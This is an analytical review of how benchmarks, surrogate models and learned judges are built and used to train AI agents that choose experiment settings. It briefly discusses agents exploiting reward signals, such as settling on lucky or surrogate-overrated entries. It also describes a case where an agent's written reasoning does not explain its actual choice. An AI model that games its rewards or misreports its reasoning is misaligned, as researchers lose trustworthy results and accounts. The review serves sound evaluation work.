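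In the published tables, many networks score close to the best one. In NAS-Bench-101, 11 other networks have a mean accuracy within two standard errors of the best network's. In NAS-Bench-201, the best search method reaches an average test accuracy of 93.92% on CIFAR-10, and random search reaches 93.70%. The best method therefore gains about 0.2 percentage points over random search, roughly as much as one network's result can change with the random seed.

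Scoring the agent on test accuracy instead of validation accuracy does little about this if both come from the same run, because a lucky set of weights does well on both. It is better to show the agent the result from one seed and base the reward on the other seeds. If the seeds are independent, an agent that sees the table only once gains nothing on average from picking an entry whose displayed result was lucky. Over a long training process, though, the policy can still learn which entries have high rewards, including those whose reward seeds were lucky.

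### Estimating the missing entries

Zela and colleagues built a surrogate for DARTS, a popular architecture search space containing more than 10^18 networks. They trained about 60,000 of these networks. They found 23,746 of them by random search and slightly more with nine other search methods, which mostly sampled better regions of the space. About 1,000 came from regions known to be bad, and the remaining 10,000 or so were for further analysis. The resulting benchmark, Surr-NAS-Bench-DARTS, was originally called NAS-Bench-301.

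A surrogate can be more accurate than a stored measurement. Zela and colleagues tested this on NAS-Bench-101, which has three runs of every network. They trained a surrogate on one run of each and used the mean of the other two as the true value. The surrogate was a graph neural network, which takes the cell's nodes and connections as input. Its predictions missed the true value by 0.34 to 0.35 points on average, depending on which seed's runs it was trained on, while the stored single run missed by 0.45. Because the "true" value is the mean of only two noisy runs, even a perfect predictor would have missed by about 0.26, assuming normally distributed noise.

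The surrogate also ranked the networks better than the single run did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.83. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so the surrogate ordered about 93.5% of pairs correctly and the single run about 91.5%.

A single entry includes the random variation of one run, while a surrogate also draws on the results of similar networks, which averages out some of that variation. This works because similar cells tend to perform alike. Ying and colleagues found that accuracies in their table remain correlated until two cells differ by about six changes. Zela and colleagues then trained the surrogate on less data and found that it gave better estimates than the stored runs if it learned from more than about 21,500 networks, some 5% of the table. For a space like this one, a builder could therefore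 get better estimates by running a twentieth of the experiments than by running all of them once.

A surrogate's smoothing reduces luck, but it can also hide real discoveries. Suppose a surrogate averaged each configuration with 15 similar ones. Noise of 0.2 points would fall to 0.05. But a configuration that was truly 0.3 points better than its neighbours would be predicted to be only 0.3 / 16, or about 0.02 points, better. A surrogate is therefore least reliable for an unusual combination that works much better than anything similar, which is what we most want a research agent to find.

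Whether a model predicts better than a single stored run also depends on the type of model. On 500 networks from the DARTS space with five runs each, a single stored run missed the mean of the other four by 0.138 points. The graph network missed by 0.113 and LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees, by 0.133, but XGBoost, a similar tree method, missed by 0.151. Zela and colleagues also note that a table's error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs per entry, so a table with enough seeds can match the models.

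### Extrapolating a learning curve

A surrogate can use the beginning of a training run as well as the configuration. This method, called learning-curve extrapolation, involves stopping the run early and predicting how it would have ended. Suppose the loss is 4.0 after 1,000 steps, 3.5 after 2,000 and 3.25 after 4,000. The second doubling of steps lowers the loss half as much as the first, which fits the curve 3 + 1,000/t, where t is the number of steps. The predicted loss at 16,000 steps is then about 3.06, and stopping at 4,000 steps uses only a quarter of the compute of the full run.

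Dong and Yang stored a score for every epoch partly so that researchers could develop such predictors. A new configuration still needs a short live run, so the method reduces the compute an experiment needs but doesn't eliminate it. The method also predicts poorly when the learning rate falls during training, because much of the improvement may come near the end, when the rate is low. A curve fitted to the early part won't show that improvement unless the predictor has learned from complete curves with the same schedule. Zela and colleagues consider combining partial curves with complete past curves a competitive alternative to their surrogates, for builders who can accept somewhat slower results.

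### Outside the sampled region

To test a surrogate on unfamiliar proposals, Zela and colleagues left out all the networks that one search method had found, trained it on the rest and used it to predict the results of those left out. The table gives three of the results for LightGBM. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The Kendall figures ignore differences below 0.1 points.

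| Search method left out | What it mostly finds | R² | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized evolution | Good networks | 0.917 | 0.834 |
| BANANAS | Very good networks | 0.909 | 0.592 |
| DARTS | Networks with many skip connections | −0.093 | 0.780 |

A skip connection passes its input on unchanged. A few help, but a cell made almost entirely of them performs badly. When the surrogate was trained without examples of such cells, it still ranked them below other networks but greatly overestimated their accuracy. If an agent were trained on these predictions, the error would mostly leave the sign of the advantage correct but distort its size, so the agent would receive too small a penalty for proposing one of these cells.

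The result for BANANAS is more worrying for agent training. The surrogate predicted the accuracy of BANANAS's networks well but ranked only about 80% of the pairs correctly, because the networks were similar in quality. As an agent improves, more of its groups will consist of candidates this close in quality.

Zela and colleagues also trained a graph-network surrogate only on networks with at least 92% accuracy and tested it on worse ones. It overestimated their accuracy, with an R² of −0.142 and a Kendall correlation of 0.293, which means it put about 65% of pairs in the right order. Two search methods run on this surrogate still progressed much as they did in live runs, probably because they soon moved on to good networks. Early in training, a policy may propose a larger share of bad configurations and would then depend more on the surrogate's worst predictions.

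For another search space, FBNet, they ran one search using only the surrogate, then trained each network that had been the best so far at some point in the search. The predicted and real results had a Spearman correlation of 0.895, but the surrogate was somewhat too optimistic about some of the last networks. This is to be expected, because a search tends to select configurations that its scorer overrates. The search made 1,000 queries, compared with 25,600 evaluations in Lin and colleagues' example of agent training.

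### What carries over to other tables

Ying and colleagues tested whether conclusions from a small table hold on a larger one by treating the 64,500 cells with at most six nodes as the small table. Three search methods finished in the same order on this subset as on the full table. This is a weak test because the subset is part of the full table and shares its images and training recipe. Dong and Yang provide a stronger one with a different set of cells, on which an evolutionary method again beat reinforcement learning, which again beat random search.

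Individual winners transfer less well than search methods. In NAS-Bench-201, the overall ranking of networks is similar on all three datasets, but the correlation drops sharply among the top networks. The evolutionary search, guided by CIFAR-10, found networks that averaged 0.45 points below the best possible accuracy on that dataset. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger image collection, the same networks were 1.77 points below the best. Some of this increase comes from the wider spread of scores on ImageNet, and the three search methods ranked in the same order on both datasets. An agent that learns how to search may therefore gain much more that it can use elsewhere than one that memorizes the winning network.

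A conclusion about methods can depend on how long the search runs. Local search, which repeatedly moves to a better neighbour of the current network, did well on small tables. Earlier researchers tried it on the DARTS space for 11.8 GPU-days and concluded that it works poorly in large spaces. Zela and colleagues reproduced this result on their surrogates within seconds, then let the search continue for about ten times as long. Local search went from the worst method to one of the best, and a longer live search confirmed this. The surrogates led to a discovery that would have taken too much compute to look for directly, but the live search was still needed to establish that it was correct.

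For language models, the Step Law carried over to several new settings. The best learning rate and batch size stayed within a narrow range for six differently shaped models with 430 million parameters. The formula's settings gave losses within 0.5% of the lowest for 16 mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and within 0.25% for three other mixtures of training data. Changing the learning-rate schedule had more effect. In the main experiments, the rate always fell to 0.00001 by the end of training. When it fell to a tenth of its peak instead, a common choice, the best peak rate was lower. An agent that learned the best values from the table would therefore choose too high a peak rate for that schedule.

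A setting's importance can also change with scale. Sukthanker and colleagues fitted a formula for perplexity to each of three search spaces. In these formulas, adding 10% more layers lowers perplexity by about 2.1% in the space of the smallest models and by 0.7% in the space of models up to 774 million parameters. An agent trained only on the small models would overestimate the benefit of extra layers in the large ones.

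### Choices for the builder

A full grid suits two or three settings, since it leaves no large gaps and makes the shape of the results easy to check. With more settings, the builder has to take a sample. A random sample covers the space evenly but contains few of the best configurations. Adding configurations found by search methods corrects this, at the risk of making the surrogate most accurate where those methods search most. Zela and colleagues compared the two approaches with 23,746 networks each. The mixed sample gave clearly better predictions for individual networks, while simulated searches looked equally realistic with both. Agent training depends on comparing individual proposals, so the mixed sample is probably the better choice.

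A builder who can do 3,000 runs can test 1,000 configurations with three seeds each or 3,000 configurations with one. Three seeds are worth having if the agent receives the raw entries. In the earlier example of equally good configurations, the best entry would look 0.37 points too good with three seeds and about 0.7 points too good with one. If a surrogate smooths the results, spreading the runs over more configurations makes more sense, but some repeats are still needed to measure the noise. Running a few hundred configurations five times each, as Zela and colleagues did, is a sensible compromise.

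The table also needs bad results. Zela and colleagues could rely largely on random samples because most poor architectures still train and produce a usable score. They warn that random sampling would work badly for training settings such as the learning rate, where many values ruin the run. They also left out networks with under 50% accuracy when they compared the surrogate with NAS-Bench-101, so its success there is little evidence that it can predict failures. If a research agent may propose a learning rate of 0.3, the builder should run some configurations at similarly high rates and store the failures. Otherwise the surrogate may return a mediocre score where a live run would have failed.

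Sampling can continue after the first surrogate is ready. Zela and colleagues suggest running the configurations with the most uncertain predictions and those with the best predicted results, then adding the new results to the data and refitting the surrogate. The configurations with the best predictions are particularly worth checking for agent training, because if the surrogate overestimates one of them, the policy is likely to settle on it.

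## Training an agent against a table of results

Guo and colleagues trained research agents on a table of results to test whether practice on experiments that need little compute helps an agent choose settings for those that need a lot. Their system, AutoLLMResearch, starts from two small language models, the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The agents practise in LLMConfig-Gym, a program that looks up their proposed settings in the table.

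### The four tasks

| Task | What the agent chooses | Options | Training experiments | Test experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Width, layers, attention heads, feed-forward sizes | 20 listed designs | Medium GPT-2-style models | Large GPT-2-style models |
| Pretraining | Learning rate, batch size | 12 × 10 grid | 60–537 million parameters, 2–8 billion tokens | 215–537 million parameters, 20–100 billion tokens |
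| Reinforcement learning | Learning rate, batch size, penalty for drifting from the starting model | 18 combinations | Exam questions, 256 examples per subject | Mathematics problems, 768 or 1,536 examples |
| Data mixture | Shares of 19 instruction datasets | 16 listed mixtures | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |

The table took more than a million GPU-hours to produce, nearly all of them for Li and colleagues' grid of learning rates and batch sizes, which supplies the pretraining task. Guo and colleagues used about 4,000 GPU-hours for their own runs, which supply the reinforcement-learning task. The architecture scores come from Sukthanker and colleagues' shared-weight networks.

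Most of the choices are among only a few options, despite the million GPU-hours of experiments. An agent that picks 5 of the 18 reinforcement-learning combinations at random has a 28% chance of including the best one, and its best pick ranks about third on average. On the pretraining grid, the best of five random picks ranks about 20th out of 120 on average, so that task leaves much more room for skill.

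### One episode

At the start of an episode, the agent receives a description of the task, the permitted settings, a budget of one to five proposals and the best results from experiments that used less compute. In one published prompt, the agent has to tune a model with 215 million parameters for training on 100 billion tokens. The prompt lists the three best settings for the same model on 2 billion tokens, which have learning rates of 0.0014 to 0.0020 and batches of 64 or 128 text sequences. It also lists the three best settings for a 120-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens, which have learning rates of 0.0028 to 0.0055 and batches of 128.

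The agent then reasons in writing, with instructions to think of five candidates, estimate the result of each and submit the most promising one. The gym returns the stored loss, which the agent uses to choose its next proposal. This repeats until the budget runs out. In the reinforcement-learning task, the gym also returns details of how the score changed during the run.

Copying the examples would work badly in this episode. The best settings under Li and colleagues' formula are a learning rate of about 0.0049 and a batch of about 540 sequences. The best settings from the same model's short runs have learning rates at least 2.5 times too low and batches at least four times too small. The agent has to work out how the best settings change as the amount of data grows.

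### Scoring the whole budget

Many search methods count only the best result found. Guo and colleagues instead score every proposal in the episode with a measure they call cumulative regret. For a budget of T proposals with results y_1 to y_T, the reward is

R = −(T × best − (y_1 + … + y_T)) / (T × best − T × worst)

where "best" and "worst" are the best and worst scores for the task. The reward is 0 if every proposal is as good as the best and −1 if every one is as bad as the worst. An agent that repeats a proposal or submits an invalid one also gets −1 for the whole episode.

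In the following example, the budget is three, the best score is 80 and the worst is 60.

| Scores of the three proposals | Best score found | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 78, 80 | 80 | −0.20 |
| 62, 64, 80 | 80 | −0.57 |
| 61, 62, 63 | 63 | −0.90 |
| 80, 78, 80 (same configuration as the first) | 80 | −1.00 |

Two of these agents find the best configuration with their last proposal, but the one with better earlier proposals gets the higher reward. Counting earlier proposals makes sense when each one represents hundreds of GPU-hours, and it prevents an agent from earning the maximum reward with one lucky guess.

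The ban on repeats makes less sense when experiments are run live. Querying the same table entry twice adds no information, but rerunning an experiment with a new seed can show that a good score was luck. An agent trained with this reward learns never to rerun anything. It also learns to use its whole budget even when its first proposal is excellent, because it earns −1 if it makes fewer than T distinct valid proposals.

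### Repairing malformed proposals

At first, about 32% of rollouts received −1 because of format errors. Architecture proposals contain long lists with one number per layer, and the agent sometimes closed a list with the wrong bracket or added an extra number. Guo and colleagues solved this by matching each invalid proposal to the valid configuration that shares the longest unbroken run of characters with it, then giving the agent that configuration's result.

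A hypothetical group of five rollouts shows why this helps. Four are valid, with rewards of −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.2, and the fifth has a misplaced bracket.

| Treatment of the fifth rollout | Its reward | Advantages of the five, divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | −1 | +0.80, +0.49, +0.18, +0.49, −1.96 |
| Matched to a valid entry | −0.2 | +1.58, 0, −1.58, 0, 0 |

When the gym rejects the malformed proposal, training reinforces all four valid rollouts, including the one with the worst configuration, so the policy mostly learns to write valid proposals. With matching, one rollout in the group is clearly best and another clearly worst, so the policy learns which configuration is better.

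The malformed proposal, however, now has an advantage of zero, so training doesn't discourage the mistake. A real training script would probably crash if it received five head counts for a four-layer model. Matching by characters can also give the agent credit for a configuration it didn't propose. For example, a learning rate of 0.002 isn't on the pretraining grid. As text, it shares five consecutive characters with 0.002762 but only four with 0.001953, which is much closer in value. An agent that proposes 0.002 might therefore get the result for a rate 38% higher.

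The agent seems to have learned the format anyway. After full training, 98.6% of its calls to the gym succeeded, up from 82.3% for the untrained model. Some of those successes may be repaired proposals, though, so the share that would run on real hardware could be lower.

### Training from the table's answers

Reinforcement learning alone worked poorly. The agent often settled on configurations that were better than their neighbours but far from the best, and over long episodes it lost track of its instructions. Guo and colleagues therefore added policy distillation before reinforcement learning, training the model to imitate successful episodes.

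To collect these episodes, they sampled 20 rollouts for each training problem and kept those that reached the table's best configuration. If none did, they took the rollout that came closest and cut off its last one or two proposals. They told a language model the best configuration and had it continue the episode towards that answer. They trained the agent on the resulting text, including the reasoning.

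| Version of the 4-billion-parameter agent | Average regret | Successful calls |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.247 | 82.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.190 | 97.9% |
| Distillation only | 0.144 | 97.0% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.035 | 98.6% |

The regret in this table measures only the best configuration the agent found. It is 0 for the best score any compared method reached and 1 for the worst, so a regret of 0 doesn't guarantee that the agent found the best entry in the table of experiment results. Without the results of experiments that used less compute in the prompt, the untrained model's regret rose to 0.302.

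Better formatting can't explain most of the improvement, because reinforcement learning alone brought the share of successful calls almost to the full method's level, but its regret was more than five times as high. Distillation alone helped more than reinforcement learning alone. It needs the measured best answers to problems that the agent has failed to solve, which only a fairly complete table can provide. A cache or an outcome predictor can score the agent's proposals but can't supply those answers.

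The fully trained agent also had lower regret than GPT-5, Gemini and o4-mini, which are far larger models. On the architecture task, its regret was about 0.01 with two or more proposals, while every competing method stayed above 0.2. The trained agent probably had an advantage, because Guo and colleagues describe prompted systems like these as starting each experiment without experience from experiments that need fewer resources.

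### Principles or remembered answers

Guo and colleagues argue that their agent learns general principles rather than memorizing configurations. It at least does more than recall exact answers, because the training and test architectures have no widths in common. The medium architectures used in training have widths of 256, 512 or 1,024, and the large ones used in testing have widths of 320, 640 or 1,280. In their case study, the untrained model chooses the smallest width at both scales. The trained agent chooses the middle width, 512 in training and 640 in the test, which improves the test score from 0.95 to 0.66 (lower is better).

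But the simple rule "take the middle width" would produce the same result. The score is the sum of the model's perplexity and the computation it needs, each normalized to its own range. Narrow models tend to have poor perplexity and wide ones need a lot of computation, so the middle is a fairly safe choice at either scale. Guo and colleagues call what the agent learned a "scaling-aware balancing rule", but their case doesn't distinguish this from a habit of picking the middle option. If perplexity counted three times as much, wider models should become more attractive, and an agent that understood the trade-off would change its choice.

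Their case study on learning rates has a different weakness. The agent must choose a rate for a 537-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. It has learned that larger models need lower rates and that more data allows slightly higher ones. It recalls that the best rate was 0.00195 for a model with 268 million parameters and 0.00069 for one with 429 million. It concludes that the right rate is between these two, adjusts upwards for the extra data and chooses 0.00195.

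This reasoning doesn't follow. The new model is larger than both earlier ones, so the agent's own rule implies a rate below 0.00069 before any adjustment for data. The rate it chose is the one it remembered for the smallest of the three models. It was still a good choice, with a loss 0.67% lower than the untrained model's choice, and Li and colleagues' formula gives a similar rate of 0.00155. But the written explanation isn't a reliable account of why the agent chose that rate. Distillation may have contributed to this, because some of its examples contain reasoning that a model wrote after being told the answer.

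The agent states the same trends as Li and colleagues' formula, which needs no trial runs. Guo and colleagues didn't compare their agent with the formula. The published version would have had an unfair advantage, since Li and colleagues fitted it partly to runs with 20 billion tokens, while the agent's training experiments stopped at 8 billion. But anyone could refit the formula to the agent's training experiments alone. If it then did as well as the agent, there would be little reason to train a language model for the pretraining task.

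### Sparse and misleading training data

Two further tests come closer to showing whether the agent relies on principles or memory. In both, Guo and colleagues compare their agent with NAP, an older method that learns from past experiments how to search but works with a fixed set of configurations.

In the data-mixture task, cutting the training experiments to about 40% and then about 20% of the original number made both methods worse, but the agent remained ahead of NAP even at 20%. This suggests that the agent doesn't need to train on most of the options, although part of its lead may come from the language model's earlier training. The prompt names the datasets in each mixture, and the model's training data probably included text about many of them.

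For the reinforcement-learning task, a deliberately misleading training set kept only experiments whose best settings were the worst ones in the test. A learning rate of 0.00001, for example, was best in training and worst in testing. With the normal training data, the agent's regret was about 0.02 and NAP's about 0.08. With the misleading data, NAP's regret rose to about 0.43. The agent also got worse, but less so, and it recovered quickly once some less misleading experiments were added.

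If the agent had only memorized the best training settings, it should have failed as badly as NAP, so its better result is the best evidence for the claim. But the agent's results still depended on where the training optima were, and a method that memorizes would also recover when the training data improved. A comparison with the untrained language model is missing. If that model did better than the agent trained on misleading data, the agent's resilience would come from its original knowledge, which the training had weakened but not removed.

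It is also unclear how much the agent uses the results it receives during an episode. Shuffling the results among the configurations would test this. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) found that prompted models chose genes for experiments about equally well with real and with shuffled results. Guo and colleagues cite this paper but don't report the same test on their agent.

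### Final tests without live runs

Guo and colleagues also used table lookups for the final tests. In their appendix, they divide the gym's stored experiments into training and test sets, and they report no live run of a configuration the agent chose.

The tests still provide evidence that training on small experiments can help an agent choose among stored options for larger ones. Outside the architecture task, the test entries are measurements from real training runs, and the agent didn't practise on them. Running the same configuration again should give a similar result, apart from differences between seeds.

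However, the larger experiments cover only five test settings for pretraining, four for reinforcement learning, and one model size each for architectures and data mixtures. The published training settings also show that the software scored the agent on the test file every five training steps. Guo and colleagues don't say how they selected the final version of the agent. If they chose the version with the best test score, the reported regret would be somewhat too low.

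Lookups also can't show how the agent would handle a new project. Someone would have to decide which options to offer, and the best settings might lie between or beyond them. Some proposals would run out of memory or fail halfway through training. A malformed list of settings would stop the program instead of returning the result of a similar list. A convincing test would give the agent a model and dataset for which no table exists, run its proposals, and compare the results with those of a simple formula using the same amount of compute.

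### The estimated savings

Guo and colleagues estimate that their approach would reduce total GPU-hours by a factor of 3.6 over 30 tasks. They extrapolated this figure linearly from the average cost on the tasks they had, without running 30 tasks, and they warn that it isn't a precise estimate for any particular use.

The compute saved depends on how often the agent is used, because the small experiments that train it must be run first. Suppose the training data takes 1,000 small experiments, and a large experiment uses 20 times as much compute as a small one. For each new task, the trained agent needs 5 large experiments and a search from scratch needs 15. The agent therefore saves 10 large experiments per task, equivalent to 200 small ones, and breaks even after five tasks. After 30 tasks, the total compute is equivalent to 4,000 small experiments with the agent and 9,000 without it, or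 2.25 times as much. After three tasks, it is 1,300 with the agent and 900 without it.

This calculation, like Guo and colleagues' formula, leaves out the compute for training the agent. For a small model on four GPUs, that is probably minor compared with the compute for the experiments. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the agent will be equally useful on all 30 tasks. Tasks that differ more from the training experiments may need more trials, or a new set of experiments that take little compute.

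### Choosing which cheap experiments to run

In AutoLLMResearch, the agent receives the best cheap results in its prompt, but a researcher usually has to decide which cheap experiments to run. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with stored results from 30 prediction problems. An agent sees a list of past experiments with their original costs, buys the results it wants and writes a formula to predict larger runs that it can't buy. The agents got no training in this environment.

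Different formulas can fit the same small runs. Suppose the loss is 3.0 after 1 billion tokens and 2.5 after 4 billion. The curves 2 + 1/√D and 3 × D^(−0.1315), where D is billions of tokens, both fit. At 2 billion tokens they differ by only 0.03, so another small run might not be enough to tell which is right. At 100 billion, they predict losses of 2.10 and 1.64. A run at 16 billion tokens would be more useful because the predictions there are 0.17 apart, but it takes more compute.

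When Meng and colleagues gave eight leading agent systems all the stored results, the systems' median R² was between 0.72 and 0.75. When the agents had to buy results, it fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, and the share of attempts that failed completely or did no better than predicting the average rose from 11% to 32%. The loss came from which experiments the agents chose rather than from buying results in stages, since agents that bought everything did about as well as those given everything at the start.

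The agents tended to choose small experiments, and some never tested the assumptions behind their formulas. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, had to predict the error of image models from the amount of training data. It studied four groups of models in detail, requested only two small-scale results for each of 14 others, and assumed that error would fall at the same rate in every group. Its predictions had an R² of −10.8, and those 14 groups accounted for 96% of the squared error. A few larger runs from those groups could have exposed the mistake.

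Spending more didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best median score and typically spent about 4% of what all the experiments would have cost. The range of scales mattered more than the amount spent. Meng and colleagues also fitted one standard formula to results selected by fixed rules, with a budget of 2% of the full cost. The median R² was −1.46 when they selected the cheapest runs from every group, and about zero when they included both cheap and expensive runs from the groups. Zero is still a poor result, but the improvement supports buying some expensive runs early instead of many more cheap ones.

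A trainer could use a table like this to teach an agent to plan experiments, but would need a different reward from the one in AutoLLMResearch. Cumulative regret penalizes the agent for every run with a bad score, even if that run shows which of two formulas is right. A reward for the accuracy of the final prediction, minus a penalty for the compute used, would encourage the agent to do such runs.

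## Predicting a run's log, score or winner with a language model

A table of stored results can't cover every program an agent might write, but a language model can read a new program and estimate what would happen if it ran. Some systems predict the full log, meaning everything the program would print, which gives the agent the most information but also leaves the most room for error. Others predict only the program's score, which of two programs would do better, or the effect of a single command.

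### The whole log

MLE-World, Ko and colleagues' predictor, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Besides the program, the package versions and the time limit, it reads a summary of the data that lists the files, the size of each table and example values from each column. It then writes four things, in this order:

- *Error type*: one of 82 labels, such as a syntax error or a missing file, including a label for a run without errors.
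- *Terminal output*: the text the program would print, including its training log and any error message.
- *Validation score*: the score the program would report.
- *Submission*: whether the program would write a file of answers for grading.

The printed text usually contains the error and the score already, but predicting them separately made the predicted text more accurate. In a smaller trial, its agreement with the real output rose from 59.4% to 62.8%.

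The training data are 497,056 programs that AIDE wrote and ran using five language models. They cover 17 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark of past competitions on the data science site Kaggle, with about 29,000 programs per task. Ko and colleagues kept the failed programs, including the roughly 52% that crashed and the 7% that ran out of time, because predictions are most useful to a search agent when a program is broken.

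The test set was 1,700 programs with no known near-duplicates in the training data. A second language model compared each predicted log with the real one. Two crashes matched if they would lead an agent to make the same repair, so both logs had to point to the same cause and the same column, file or argument. Two successful runs matched if their main scores were within 15% of each other. This judge agreed with human labels on 96.7% of 120 cases.

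| Predictor | Log matches | Error type correct | Score within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 77.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 41.1% | 57.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, prompted | 17.8% | 27.5% | 16.3% |
| Copying the record of the most similar training program | 28.0% | 41.1% | 55.6% |
| Most common error type and median score for the task | – | 34.2% | 55.2% |

Copying the log of a similar program rarely works because one changed line can cause a different error. MLE-World has therefore probably learned something about how code leads to outcomes. Its accuracy depends on how much of the outcome is visible in the code. It recognised all 161 syntax errors but only 62% of the 81 timeouts, because recognising a timeout requires estimating the running time from the size of the model and the data.

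Ko and colleagues also tested MLE-World on 300 programs from three tasks that they had left out of its training data. Its agreement with the real log fell to 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for the best prompted model. The prompted model named the error type slightly more often (63.7% versus 60.3%). Much of MLE-World's lead on familiar tasks therefore seems to come from training on thousands of earlier runs on the same data. Similar accuracy on a new task may require running many programs on it first, which would use some of the compute that the predictor is meant to save.

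### Deciding when to run the program

MLE-World also gives each prediction a confidence, which is its probability for the most likely error type. If it assigns 0.7 to "no error", 0.2 to a missing file and 0.1 to everything else, it predicts a successful run with a confidence of 0.7. On the held-out programs, the predicted error types, logs and scores were all more often correct when the confidence was higher.

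Once the search has chosen a program, these rules determine whether it runs:

- A program with a new best predicted score always runs.
- A program that MLE-World expects to time out never runs.
- Any other program runs if the confidence is below a threshold. The threshold is 0.50 for predicted successes and either 0.56 or 0.83 for predicted failures, depending on the search method.

If the program isn't run, the agent continues from the predicted output. The threshold is higher for predicted failures because they take little time to check. The median predicted failure crashed within 3 seconds, while the median predicted success took 115 seconds. Running a predicted failure also gives the agent the exact error message.

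These rules reduced execution time by 30–40% across five search methods. The largest saving was in a 12-hour search, where execution time fell from 7.9 to 4.8 hours. Average solution quality stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Confidence accounts for only part of the saving. The threshold for predicted successes has very little effect, because on the held-out programs it would have skipped 99.6% of the running time. The search therefore runs a program predicted to succeed almost only when its predicted score would be a new best. To isolate the effect of confidence, Ko and colleagues replaced the thresholds with a coin toss in one of the search methods. The final quality was nearly identical, but each search used 5.5 hours of execution with the coin toss and 4.5 with the confidence rule, 19% less.

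Running every proposal that is predicted to be the new best would also be useful in training, because it would expose the overrated proposals that distort rewards most. It wouldn't help a good proposal that the predictor confidently underrates, because that proposal would never run.

### The score

MLE-World's predicted score was within 5% of the real one for 78.1% of programs. Giving every program the median score for its task and stage (a new draft, a repair or an improvement) comes that close for 55.2%. The median would be useless as a training reward, however, because programs from the same starting point would all receive the same score. A predictor can therefore come close to the real scores without identifying the best of several programs for the same task.

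Ko and colleagues tested this more directly at 153 points taken from earlier searches. At each point, a 9-billion-parameter model wrote four programs. The researchers ran all four and compared several ways of choosing one. A program's quality is the percentage of entries on the competition's human leaderboard that it beats, and an invalid submission counts as zero.

| How to choose among the four programs | Mean percentile | Valid submissions |
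|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.9 | 26.1% |
| At random among those MLE-World expects to work | 16.4 | 41.9% |
| The highest predicted score among those | 17.1 | 42.5% |
| The best real validation score | 19.8 | 47.1% |

Avoiding predicted failures raised the result by 5.5 points. Ranking the remaining programs by predicted score added only 0.7 points, which is less than the standard error of 0.8. One reason is that in 80 of the 153 cases, MLE-World predicted that none of the four programs would work, which left nothing to rank. MLE-World is mainly useful here for detecting broken code, so it would probably help less with a stronger agent whose programs nearly always run.

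### The better of two programs

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) found in early trials that language models were unreliable at forecasting absolute results, so it used them to rank programs instead. Picking the better of two programs doesn't require predicting either one's score.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, tested how well prompted models predict which of two programs will get the better test score. They used 18,438 pairs of programs that AIDE and a similar agent wrote for 26 MLE-bench tasks, excluding programs that crashed and pairs with ambiguous results. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program in 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 in 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program is correct in 50.8% of pairs.

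Part of the judges' accuracy comes from a written report on the data. GPT-5.1 writes a script that measures properties of the dataset, a person checks the output, and GPT-5.1 turns the numbers into prose, such as a warning that only 8.5% of the examples are positive. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy was 56.7% with the task description and code alone, 59.0% with the numbers added and 61.3% with the prose. With a report on an unrelated dataset, it was 56.8%, so the improvement depended on the report's content.

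Zheng and colleagues then built the judge into AIDE to make ForeAgent. At each improvement step, ForeAgent writes ten candidates, the judge compares them in pairs, and ForeAgent runs only the winner. The judge's choice counts only if its stated confidence is at least 0.7. On five scientific tasks, ForeAgent reached its best results in about a sixth of AIDE's execution time, and the share of human competitors it beat was 6% higher. Its attempts to improve a program raised the test score 53% of the time, compared with 30% for AIDE.

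Foster and colleagues' judge chooses among 15 candidates in a knockout tournament and also sees earlier programs with their real scores. On 20 research tasks, it raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score gave 0.748, so the judge achieved about 40% of that improvement without running the other 14. A version that also runs small pilot experiments scored higher than 0.711.

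A knockout tournament needs a very accurate judge because the best candidate has to win every round. With 16 candidates, there are four rounds. If the judge is right 61.5% of the time in each round, the best candidate has a 0.615⁴, or 14%, chance of winning the tournament. At 79.4% accuracy, the chance is 40%.

### Training the judge on real results

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ForeCritic, a judge with 9 billion parameters and 79.4% accuracy. ForeCritic reads the task, the data report and both programs, then gives the probability that each program would win, without writing any reasoning or predicting a log. Lee and colleagues call any model that chooses directly in this way a "world reward model". They trained ForeCritic on real results from 5,000 of Zheng and colleagues' pairs and tested it on 12,438 others.

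| Test pairs | Before training | ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|
| All 12,438 | 54.5% | 79.4% |
| At least one program not seen in training (5,996) | 54.1% | 77.2% |
| Neither program seen in training (501) | 48.1% | 71.5% |

General-purpose judges reached 53–62% on the same collection or parts of it. ForeCritic's lead is large, but in about half of the test pairs, both programs had appeared in other pairs during its training. The figures in the table imply an accuracy of about 81.5% on those pairs. Some of that may come from memorization of which programs did well, so 71.5% is the better estimate for new code.

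Lee and colleagues argue that the pairs with two unseen programs are simply harder, because the untrained model also did worse on them. But the untrained model was close to guessing throughout, so it is a poor measure of difficulty. All 26 tasks also appeared in training. On 91 pairs of new programs, mostly from tasks outside the collection, ForeCritic was right in 70.3% of judgments and a prompted DeepSeek model in 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

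Zheng and colleagues found that even in live runs, the program with the better validation score also had the better test score in only 72.2% of pairs. ForeCritic is more accurate overall because it learned from the test scores, which an agent never sees. For new programs, it is about as accurate as validation scores.

ForeCritic's probabilities are also fairly reliable. In the 38% of pairs where it gave one program a probability of at least 0.9, it was right 95.2% of the time. A trainer could accept these predictions and run only the programs in the remaining pairs. However, the collection leaves out near-ties, which become more common as an agent improves.

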